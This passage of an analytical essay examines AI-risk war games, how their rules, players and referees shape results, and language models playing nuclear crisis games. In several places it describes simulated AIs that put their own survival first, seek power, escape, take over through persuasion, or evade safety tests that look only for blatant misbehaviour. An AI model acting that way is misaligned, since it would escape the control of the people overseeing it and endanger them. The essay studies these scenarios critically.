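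One purpose CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A game can do this whether or not the risks are large, and it can affect the people who run it as well as those who play. The facilitators say that leading the games made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They had noticed that players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI. This is a weak reason to change one's mind about China, because the players were mostly Western and chose to portray it that way. The facilitators also argue that rival states should guarantee each other's independence before anyone deploys radically transformative AI. This argument is stronger because people can assess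 it without relying on the games.

*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a March 2025 article by the American news site Axios, included very little of this caution. It reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. As evidence, it quoted the finding that companies emphasise safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. It did not mention that the rules reward companies for delaying safety work, that the designers sped up AI progress, or that the findings were the recollections of three people who had helped make the game.

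Gruetzemacher and colleagues made this omission easier. The quoted sentence comes from the opening summary of the 2024 version of their study, which describes each of the twelve groups in a line or two, without the rules that the table lists beside each one.

The games would support the alarm only if they would probably have gone differently had the alarm been mistaken. Suppose real AI companies would slow down when their systems looked dangerous. The rules would still have put players at a disadvantage for doing safety work early, and the facilitators would probably still have reported that companies neglected it.

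Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening at the time. He may have been right about American politics, but the game has a dice roll that can change the president every four years. He also hoped that members of the Trump administration would play and realise that AI development needs some coordination. That is a reasonable use of a teaching game, and officials who played it might well come to agree with him, but they would have played under a rule that lets one unsafe system ruin the ending for everyone.

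## The players and the roles they are given

The designers of a war game decide which actors it includes, and an actor they leave out can't affect the result. They also decide who plays each role, and a player can only act out her own idea of a president or a rival state. In the Arden game, Apex's chief executive could blame her broken promise on her investors because nobody was playing them. Someone playing the investors might have told her that they could accept a delay.

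Some games have very few roles. In RAND's Day After exercises, every player advises the same American president, and nobody plays China or the rogue AI. The AI Futures Project's exercise has a much wider range of roles, including one for the AI.

### The AI Futures exercise

The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI system that writes software better than any person, and China has stolen a copy and is running it. The AI Futures Project starts there because it is the last point where the scenario feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The designers think governments are unlikely to intervene much before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

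*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the president of the United States, another played a chief of staff, and a third played the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months. A facilitator from the project led the game, and the players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

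The man who played the safety community spoke for thousands of people who often disagree. He couldn't split into factions or fail to reach a decision in time. Another session had a single role for Europe. Casting one person as a movement or a continent keeps a four-hour game manageable, but it probably makes these groups look more united and decisive than they are.

Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions have ended in a world war. The designers also report cyberattacks in every session, which is to be expected because the game opens just after one side has stolen the other's AI.

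The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says that about 25 of these exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed its scenario. The group's *About Us* page gives a vaguer figure of "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people. With 8 to 14 players each, a dozen exercises would have had at most 168 places and 25 would have had between 200 and 350, so the higher figure fits better with "hundreds".

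The *AI 2027* writers say that they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and that they scrapped their first full draft and started again. But early players influenced the scenario, and it now supplies the opening situation for later players, some of whom have probably read it. So if a new group ends up in a race between the United States and China, that result does not independently confirm the scenario. Its forecasts can at least be compared with what AI companies have done since.

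### A person playing the AI

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The designers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. In a later session, the player drew the AI's goals from a set that included aligned goals (those its makers would want), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

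Drawing the AI's goals at random prevents a player who likes dramatic endings from choosing to be a villain. But the designers still set the odds. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in 80% of sessions and an aligned one never does. If the draw produces a misaligned AI half the time, the AI takes over in 40% of all sessions. If it produces one a quarter of the time, the AI takes over in 20%. The number of AI takeovers is therefore weak evidence about the real risk, since the designers could halve it by changing the draw.

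The designers can learn more from what happens after the draw. Thomas Kwa, who has played in two sessions, describes one in which the AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they mostly tested for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Kwa adds that, as far as he knows, no good tests exist for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test environments are hard to build. Specialists can check his claim about real tests without relying on the game.

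Adler points out the more basic problem that he isn't a superintelligence. A real one would probably have had better plans than any of his, and he had only half an hour to invent several months of its behaviour. If people keep control in a session, they may have done so only because a human was playing the AI. But if the AI wins with plans that an ordinary person thought of, a cleverer AI could presumably have won too, provided that the game was realistic about what an AI could do and whom it could reach.

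That condition is hard to meet for persuasion. A player can't show superhuman persuasiveness by talking to the person who plays the president, so the designers or the facilitator have to decide how persuasive the AI is. *AI 92 Behind the Curve* lists lessons from an AI war game, including that assumptions about when such abilities appear had a big effect on how things played out. Kwa came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, because beyond a certain level everyone important would need AI advisers. But he isn't sure that real AI systems will be as persuasive as those in these games.

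One player also has to represent a very large number of AI systems. If she gives them all the same goals, they cooperate perfectly, because one person decides for all of them. In Kwa's session, the player played AIs with different instructions, which often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who was physically at the computers writing the instructions. Another participant estimated that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power and money, so he thought it reasonable to model only a few groups. This is reasonable as long as computing power stays that concentrated, which is an assumption about the future.

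Intelligence Rising has no AI player; dice and the facilitator decide what the system does. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game its reporter watched in Paris, in which a team deployed an AI without being sure it was safe. The AI improved itself, escaped and killed everyone with new nanotechnology. No player had to choose those steps, and nobody could bargain with the AI or try to deceive it. A human playing the AI is a poor substitute for a superintelligence, but gives the other players someone to respond to.

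### What changed when China was the careful one

Kwa's two sessions differed mainly in which government was careful. In the first, the American government was much more competent and much more worried about AI than he expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players would expect in reality, and the AIs won easily.

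Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks had failed in the first session, the United States would probably have won the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China was therefore happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second session, China had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk.

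The second session shows that, at least within the game, one careful and competent great power is not always enough to keep AI under control, though a designer who had seen only the first session might have concluded that it was. This suggests that the designers should ask which power is careful and what it can offer the others.

But two sessions can't show how often a careful China would fail. If changing the role made no difference and humans won half of all sessions, two sessions would still end differently half the time. Five sessions of each kind would be much better evidence. By chance alone, humans would win all five with a careful United States and lose all five with a careful China only one time in 1,024.

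The AI's player also drew new goals between the sessions, and a lucky draw in the first session could have made the humans' task easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought the person playing China could have been more aggressive, and wanted to see someone try again by pressing for a deal early. There was little time to reach one, since play began only about nine months before superintelligence.

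The designers called the second version "Optimal China", but a player instructed to be competent can only do the best she can think of in an afternoon, which may not be optimal. China's failure also depended on the person playing the American president. If that player had thought real presidents would listen to a rival's warnings, the same Chinese strategy might have worked.

Kwa's argument about bargaining power is more useful than the score of one win each. Analysts can estimate how much computing power each country has and ask what Brazil would risk by siding with China. They might decide he is wrong about Brazil and still accept the rest of his argument.

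### Who came to play Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Five of them, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on the dangers of AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games for themselves, usually with 8 to 12 players. Half of those groups were university courses, training courses or student groups, seven were think tanks or other non-profits, and four were AI companies. The study has no category for government departments, though it lists three groups only as "other".

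The groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, so they tended to come from circles already interested in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

Players with this background probably affected the results. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these players may have been expressing their personal views, or that a team may have cynically used the cause to gain soft power. The pattern therefore may not show how companies or governments would behave under pressure.

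The same bias makes it more surprising that no team delayed deployment over safety concerns. This would have been easy to dismiss if the players had never worried about AI. But the rules put teams that delayed at a disadvantage, and losing a game has no real victims. The result is therefore a weak reason to doubt that personal concern is enough to make someone stop.

Players with a technical background often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions or markets. Most teams had only two or three members, so one engineer could change how a company behaved. The facilitators also found that players were more creative in person than online, where email sometimes distracted them.

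Players resisted some ideas even when the rules allowed them. They often objected to a future in which a single company became rich enough to control everything. They may have been right about how markets work, but the facilitators suspect that some failed to imagine an extreme outcome, and cite the East India Company's power in the 18th century as a precedent. Either way, designers won't learn much about how governments would deal with such a company if the players refuse to believe in it.

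### Playing a foreign government, or the other party

Intelligence Rising has a similar problem to the Newport games, in which Americans played the Japanese side. Its players were mostly European and American, and the facilitators noticed that many were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They add that it isn't clear whether confident players were also accurate.

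This discomfort might explain why the Chinese team usually seemed consistent and careful about AI safety. A player who isn't sure what the Chinese government would do may avoid bold moves and choose whatever seems sensible to her. China would then look cautious and predictable in the game, perhaps only because the player was cautious. The designers could check this by having people with long experience of Chinese politics play the role, ideally in several games.

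Facilitators also have their own idea of how a country behaves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that races led to last-minute negotiations more often when players portrayed American or Chinese leaders "more realistically". But nobody knows how a Chinese leader would act on the eve of radically transformative AI, so the three facilitators, who all live in Britain or the United States, were comparing the players' idea of China with their own.

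Even American players struggled to switch between presidents of different parties, so familiarity with a country doesn't solve the problem. A player may have spent an hour negotiating a treaty with China as a Democrat when a dice roll makes her a Republican. She then has to decide whether to keep her own treaty, and abandoning it is the easiest way to show that she has changed roles. The designers could give the role to a different person after each change of party, preferably someone who knows the new party well.

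The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes another approach, in which an AI system plays the rival state. The institute used this approach in an Arctic crisis game with NATO defence attachés in November 2025.

### A weak actor among great powers

Intelligence Rising normally has four teams, all of them powerful. In the early free-form games, the designers tried adding actors that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it. Those players could do very little and rarely affected the outcome. The designers therefore think a small number of actors can produce fairly plausible stories, although they would still like someone to run a game with many more.

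The experiment may show that weak actors are unimportant. But the facilitator decided what they could achieve, and the game was mainly about who would build radically transformative AI. A trade union or a church might greatly influence how people respond to AI and still have nothing to do in such a game.

Designers may also leave out an actor that seems unimportant at the time but later becomes important. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is not among the usual roles in Intelligence Rising, released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best. TIME reports that this ended Washington's belief in a comfortable American lead. In the game, DeepSeek could have appeared only if the facilitator introduced it as an outside event.

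The non-profit Sentient Futures put weak actors at the centre of a game in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal-welfare movement played four rounds over three hours. The organisers adapted the AI Futures exercise to test whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI advanced quickly. They gave participants roles that matched their expertise, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media.

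The game began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-managed system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates ran large campaigns against it in Africa, but consumers mostly ignored them because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but then American companies developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. By the last round, the United States and China were heading for war and hardly anyone was thinking about animals.

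Sentient Futures observed that all its runs ended with the two countries escalating towards war. This is weak evidence that AGI would lead to war, because every run used a version of the same exercise, built around a race between those countries. The players were also animal advocates acting as presidents and generals, and real officials might make different choices. A real American president might not use an early move on cultivated meat, for example, and real officials might be better at avoiding a war.

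The organisers also concluded that ordinary campaigning doesn't have time to work. One player felt the movement's usual strategies had "lost all potency". But a campaign that takes ten years can't succeed in a game that covers only a year or two, whatever its merits. To learn whether public pressure would still work, the designers would need either a longer game or a reason to think AI will advance so fast that real campaigners have equally little time.

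The advocates probably learned more from details about their own movement, which they know well. In the game, the government took away some groups' charitable status, and major funders stopped supporting animal-rights organisations. Groups that had formed a coalition early coped better. Lawyers can examine how easily a government could take away charitable status. One player said that the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared", and the groups can check this by asking each other for their plans.

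The strike also shows why weak actors can be worth including. Employees can put pressure on an AI company only while it needs them, so campaigners who rely on sympathetic employees should act before AI can replace them. In a game with only governments and companies, nobody would have had a reason to think about this.

The organisers would make players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race if they ran the game again. That would give advocates more practice, but the organisers could no longer find that great powers ignore animals in a crisis, because the rules would prevent players from ignoring them.

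### Experts and everyone else

A game costs much less to run with students than with senior officials, so designers want to know whether the two groups play differently. To find out, they would need to give both groups the same game and compare the results. If eight in ten students broke Apex's promise but only three in ten executives did, a designer who had used only students would greatly overestimate how likely companies are to break such promises.

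Gruetzemacher and colleagues had some of the evidence needed for this comparison. Their players ranged from people with no special knowledge of AI to specialists, and expertise varied mostly from one game to another. But they report the patterns for all 43 games together, so readers can't tell whether AI companies and student groups behaved differently.

They had the impression that players knew more about AI risk as the years passed, and then concentrated more on the hard parts of racing and coordination. They also thought that players worried mainly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, especially before ChatGPT came out in 2022. This suggests that what people know affects what they discuss, but it doesn't show that knowledge changes their decisions. AI also changed over the same period, so even well-informed players might have discussed different things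 by 2024.

The twelve players in Paris included former government officials, AI researchers and academics, but they still raced. When human-level AI came within reach in one turn, nobody put any resources into safety research, although the moderator kept warning them where this would lead. Companies also usually raced in the 43 earlier games, in which many of the players were students. Perhaps experience makes little difference to how people behave in a race, or perhaps the rules encourage racing so strongly that they hide its effect. TIME's reporter noted that the game's makers had built their view of AGI into the rules.

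At least one set of games had players who would have faced the real decisions. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began planning for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate how the United States and China would act, including by role-playing the two countries against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't reveal how the exercises ended.

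## How the outcome of each move is decided

A player can order any action, but someone else has to decide whether it works. Suppose the president in the Arden game announces that the government is nationalising Apex. By the end of the turn, she might control the company's AI system, or she might face a lawsuit and find the building empty. Players of AI games often try this move, and there is no close precedent to show what would happen. The facilitator could decide the outcome in at least five ways.

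### Five rulings on one move

The designers could write a rule before play, which lets players see the odds and dispute them in advance. For example, the president might roll two dice and succeed on a total of 8 or more, a 42% chance. If Apex has had a serious accident in the past year, she adds 2 to the total, which raises her chance to 72%. Halsey Alfa, a US Naval War College programme that games a naval war in the Pacific, relies largely on tables of this kind. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme's staff take their figures from exercises, weapons tests, intelligence and earlier games, and that both sides can consult most of the tables.

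But the designers of the Arden game invented the bonus for an accident, and a president who has read the rule will wait for an accident before she acts. After a few runs, someone might report that governments intervene only after disasters, even though the rule encouraged that behavior. The table also leaves out anything its designers didn't think of, such as Apex's engineers leaving for Boreal.

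Without a table, the facilitator could ask an expert. A constitutional lawyer might rule that the courts will block the takeover for a year, while a former defence official might rule that emergency powers will put the president in charge by Friday. Either can consider details that no table covers. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college's war gaming department, told the same forum that experts still apply rules, which they have built from personal experience and keep in their heads. Nobody else can inspect those rules, and the experience behind them may not fit the situation in the game. Pellegrino doubts, for example, that anyone can really tell him how to repel twenty bombers at sea. Experts in a large game also have little time to explain their rulings. In Global 14B, an earlier game at the college, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and a schedule of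 two moves a day leaves adjudicators about two hours per move.

In a matrix game, players give reasons why a move will succeed or fail. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, an article from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes the steps and credits the idea to Chris Engle. Suppose Arden's president tries to take over Apex. She argues that the takeover will work because the law allows it and the flaw in the power grid has frightened the public. Apex's chief executive replies that the courts and her own engineers will resist. The referee weighs the arguments, sets a probability of, say, 40%, and rolls dice. Everyone has heard the case for each side, but not why the referee chose 40% rather than 60%. The method also favours players who argue well. It suits secret moves badly, because the president can't defend a secret plan to seize Apex without telling Apex about it.

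The players could also drop the dice and talk until they agree on what happened. CSIAC warns that this is slow, since everyone has to take part in every ruling. Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead war game designer at the research organisation CNA, defends a version in which experts debate and compromise on a plausible outcome. He thinks the result is accurate enough for most purposes, because a game's biggest source of error is that people can't predict their own future decisions. But compromise can produce an outcome that nobody thought likely. If half the room expects a complete takeover and the other half expects a complete failure, they may settle on the government buying a majority stake. The record would then show only the outcome they accepted, without their disagreement.

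Finally, a computer model could work out the consequences. STORM, a military simulation that Burns and colleagues describe, can run thirty days of ground combat in seconds. For Apex, a programmer would have to enter the rate at which engineers resign after the takeover. At 1% a month, the company keeps 89% of them after a year, and at 5% it keeps 54%. The program would apply either rate consistently and could repeat the calculation thousands of times. Players who saw only the output might not realize that the rate was a guess.

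### Millennium Challenge 2002

Whatever the method, the people in charge can still overrule the result, as Ugaki reportedly did before Midway. The most famous modern case is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that the US Joint Forces Command held in the summer of 2002. It combined computer simulation with real troops and ships to test new ideas about winning wars quickly with superior information. The American side was called Blue, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led Red, its enemy in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, who headed the command, promised reporters that Red could win. "This is free play," he said, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

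Early in the game, Van Riper decided to strike first at a fleet of 16 American ships, according to OODA Loop, which draws on the newsletter Inside the Pentagon. Focal Points' *Beware the Millennium Challenge War Game*, an opinion piece and so a weaker source, adds that his forces stayed off the radio. They then overwhelmed the fleet's defences with cruise missiles, some fired from commercial ships, and small boats full of explosives. According to the National Security Archive (2024), they defeated the battle group in ten minutes.

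The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended this by saying that a side killed on the first day would otherwise sit idle, whereas reviving it gave the organisers "13 more days' worth of experiment". *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post that quotes him, finds the reasoning sensible. It also argues that Van Riper had surprised a mostly defenceless fleet in a place where it would not normally have been. If that is right, Red's victory was also partly a result of the game's design.

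The organisers also had equipment and procedures to try out. A naval experiment called Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet was part of the same operations. The Naval Postgraduate School's report on it covers subjects including a high-speed vessel, a network for directing naval fire, mine warfare and a planning process. Sailors couldn't practise with any of these if their fleet stayed sunk, so refloating the ships was reasonable for the same reason as bringing back *Kaga*.

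The organisers' next steps are harder to defend. They ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and told it not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. They also banned some of Red's weapons and tactics and sometimes revealed where its units were. Van Riper told the Army Times that the free-play contest advertised by Kernan had become "a scripted exercise". According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that officials had constrained free play so that Blue would win.

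Some of these orders may have helped the trials, since paratroopers can't practise what they do on the ground if Red shoots them down on the way. But if Red is ordered not to fire, a successful landing is no evidence that the troops would survive enemy fire. Blue would have won under those orders whether or not the new ideas were any good, so the victory should not have made anyone more confident in them.

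Van Riper set out his objections on 12 August 2002 in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. A researcher at the National Security Archive requested the document in 2013, and it became public in 2024. Van Riper calls his evaluations subjective and admits that his staff could watch Blue apply its operational ideas but could not observe the technical and procedural trials. He was therefore well placed to judge whether Red had been free to fight, but not whether the trials justified the restrictions. The 752-page official final report calls the exercise a "major milestone" and the loss of a whole carrier group "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review.

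The organisers could have kept both purposes by separating them. They could have recorded Red's attack, along with the flaws in the set-up, as the result of the free-play test, and announced that the remaining days were an equipment trial with no winner.

### The adjudicator as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, thinks that honest umpires can distort a game as badly as dishonest ones. In *Adjudication* (2011), he starts with ordinary battles, where an adjudicator can use physics and a long record of small fights to work out what could happen when two units meet. She then picks one of those outcomes, either by rolling dice or by choosing the one that gives the players a problem the game's sponsors want to study.

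No such record exists for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The adjudicator has to decide what could happen, what did happen, and what to tell each team, though she understands the situation no better than the players do. If she also wants to steer them towards the sponsors' questions, she has to predict how they will react, which is what the game is supposed to reveal. She therefore becomes the dominant player without meaning to, and no analyst studies her moves.

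Downes-Martin doesn't think expert advisers solve this. Designers usually invite senior people as advisers, and he cites psychological research in which experienced people overestimated their control over events. He also asks why the advisers aren't playing if they understand the problem better than the players. In the version he published later, Downes-Martin (2013) limits the criticism to games that explore unfamiliar problems and exempts games that teach officers about well-understood ones.

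Pellegrino's partial answer is that analysts should study the players' decisions rather than the adjudicated results. That works for the last turn of a game, but before then each decision is a response to the previous ruling. If the facilitator rules that Arden's takeover of Apex has failed, the president may turn to a treaty with Belmar instead, and the designers will record a preference for diplomacy that would not have appeared under a different ruling.

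Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study the adjudicators the same way they study the players. He also wants games to compare the message each team meant to send with the one its rival received. A 2009 nuclear game at the college compared the messages but didn't study the adjudicators. He hypothesizes that beliefs carry over from a game to real life better than decisions do, because people hold on to their beliefs even against contrary evidence. This is hard to apply in practice because, as he notes, people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable. But even analysts who don't accept the hypothesis can record what an adjudicator believed when she made a ruling.

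### Rulings in Intelligence Rising

AI games have the problem that worries Downes-Martin, because players can attempt almost anything and most of it has never happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising needs a lot of on-the-spot judgement, and that facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system. Each of the three facilitators led between 15 and 20 games, some jointly, but the study combines their results, so readers can't tell whether companies were nationalised more often, or systems failed more often, under one facilitator than another. The difference in handling safety could matter a great deal, because the safety roll often decides how the story ends.

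The extra checks on American nationalisation could stand for a legal challenge as well as opposition in Congress. For a legal challenge, the facilitator compared the government's soft power with the company's. If a government has a 60% chance of passing each check (an invented figure), adding a second check lowers its chance of success from 60% to 36%.

These checks affect the study's larger conclusions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that China was generally more successful than the United States at coordinating safe development at home, largely because it could nationalise its companies more easily. They also think nationalisation gives players their best chance of winning, especially alongside an international agreement. So part of China's apparent advantage comes from the facilitators' view of Congress and the American courts. The facilitators may well be right about both, but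 a historian who knew how American governments had seized companies in wartime might have demanded fewer checks, and China would then have looked less unusual.

Similarly, the study suggests that American companies escape outright seizure late in the game because they have accumulated so much soft power and money. When the facilitator decided outcomes by comparing soft power, that method would itself produce this result.

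### Asking each party whether it cheated

In a few games, the teams signed a treaty to slow down AI development or to develop radically transformative AI together. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it was complying or trying to defect, and say how easy cheating would be, given the effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one party defected.

This is weaker evidence against such treaties than it sounds, because any of the four parties can cheat. If each party independently defects 20% of the time, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With only two parties it would be 36%. To keep the four-party figure below 20%, each party could defect only about 5% of the time. A facilitator could therefore report that somebody usually cheats even if four out of five answers were honest. The individual answers would be much more useful, particularly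 since Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the defector usually had a lot of research capacity.

When the facilitator asks players whether they will break the treaty, the question may also prompt some of the cheating, because it suggests the option to players who had never thought of it. Cheating is also easier in the game, since a player only has to say yes, while a real company would have to hide a data centre and keep its staff quiet.

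A control team can also distort a game by not asking the players what they intend. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who has studied Cold War games, told the forum that policymakers in them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had written an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the control team put it into effect before the players could confirm it. The players said later that with more time to discuss it they might not have used the weapons. Someone at the forum said that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it, and that the control team should have checked.

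In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator could avoid both problems by treating defection as an ordinary secret move that uses one of a team's two policy actions. Only players who wanted to cheat would then do so, and they would have one less action to use on something else.

### What a detailed model adds, and what it costs

The Naval War College replaced much of this judgement with calculation in Global 21 (2026). Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. More than 700 people played for nine days of 20 hours each, a total of 180 hours, which is nearly as long as the 43 games of Intelligence Rising combined.

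A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped adjudicators work out which ships each side could find and track, though it covered only some of the surface ships. Compton and colleagues say that detailed modelling made combat results more accurate, and the tools also stored data for later analysis. Philip Costello, a navy engineer who brought models to earlier games at the college, makes a stronger claim. He told NAVSEA, the navy command responsible for building ships, that a model gives players more confidence than "a group of subject matter experts debating" and shows them what will most likely happen. Participants at the college's 2022 forum warned against assuming that a model of complex warfare gives better answers than experts do.

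The tools needed more computers, specialists and floor space. They also needed details that admirals don't normally decide, such as a ship's exact course or the number of missiles in a salvo, so the designers had a few players act as watch officers and make these choices minute by minute while the simulation ran. Analysts had to separate the watch officers' decisions from the commanders', because the game was mainly about the commanders.

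Compton and colleagues also worry that designers will start to fit their games to the models. If a simulation takes an hour, designers may plan turns around it, and if it accepts only certain kinds of order, players may have to stop giving the others. In an AI game, a program that could process budgets but not promises would exclude the corridor conversation between Arden's president and Apex's chief executive.

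### Why AI has no equivalent

Global 21 could use models of detection because engineers understand radar and navies can test their sensors at sea. If a model overstates how far a ship can detect things, someone can use measurements from those tests to correct it.

An AI game would need a model of how research effort and safety work affect what happens when somebody deploys a very advanced system. Nobody can validate such a model yet, because nobody has deployed radically transformative AI. Measurements from today's systems might help, but someone would still have to guess whether they apply to much more capable ones.

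How people play would depend on the missing numbers. In the Arden game, suppose Apex's new system has a 30% risk of causing a disaster if the company does no safety testing. Three units of testing cut that risk to about 4% if each unit halves it, but only to about 26% if each unit removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. In the first case, a sensible chief executive does the testing. In the second, she may decide that it isn't worth losing the race for, and observers will describe her as reckless. Both assumptions fit the evidence so far, because it includes no deployments of this kind.

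More computing power would not help the designers choose between the two models, and a language model acting as referee would have no more evidence than they do. The designers can still publish the figure they used and say they guessed it. They can also ask the chief executive what figure she had in mind when she made her decision, because her choice means something different if she was imagining the other model.

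## Language models as players and referees

A language model can fill almost any role in a war game, including the facilitator's, but designers mostly use one as a player. To have a model play Arden's president, a designer writes a prompt, the text the model responds to. In the prompt, the designer describes her position, what she knows about Belmar and perhaps a goal, such as reaching AGI first, then asks for a move, either in free text or from a menu. A program collects every player's move, works out the results and adds them to the next prompt. The model has only the information about earlier moves that the program includes in the prompt, so the designer also decides how much of the game Arden's president can recall.

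With language models as players, nobody has to gather a dozen officials for a game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expect AI players to allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The program can also save the reasons a model gives for each move, though these may not be what produced the move.

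### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known games of this kind, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and a cautious president who worried about looking weak, while the other had a much larger army and an unpredictable leader. In each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and both sides acted at the same time.

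Each player could see its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and serious deceptions stayed on record for longer. Nuclear moves, including threats, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. The rival saw the resulting move but was not told it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident had made a lesser move more severe. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

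The 95% figure may be a little too high. Payne gave each action a number that the players couldn't see, and he counts anything from 450 upwards as nuclear use. But two of the options above 450 are threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and no strike followed, nuclear weapons were used in only 17 games, which is still 81%.

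### What the rules rewarded

After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession while its rival attacked therefore lost territory, and the scoring gave it nothing in return. Threats to destroy cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The players couldn't see the numbers, but they could see who was gaining territory.

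This rule explains some of what Payne presents as evidence about strategy. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games against the other models despite having more nuclear power, and he concludes that weapons are useless to a state that won't use them. That may be true of real states, but in this game a player that held back would lose territory whatever weapons it had.

Some of the prompts also pushed players towards nuclear use. In one scenario, the enemy is about to launch a first strike, and success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, allies will defect if the player backs down.

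GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne thinks the deadline made the difference. If so, a model could seem safe in one test and be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. His best evidence is a contest over mineral deposits with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games although the prompt didn't mention them. But the contest was also winner-takes-all, so he would need to run it again without the deadline to be sure.

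### Other models and other games

Two earlier studies led researchers to expect escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play eight invented nations, and some games started after an invasion or a cyberattack. The nations' possible actions ranged from negotiating trade agreements to using nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed some escalation, but peaceful actions were more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

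*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion between the players or just to state the team's moves. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, so a designer can't assume that a model told to be a retired admiral will play like one.

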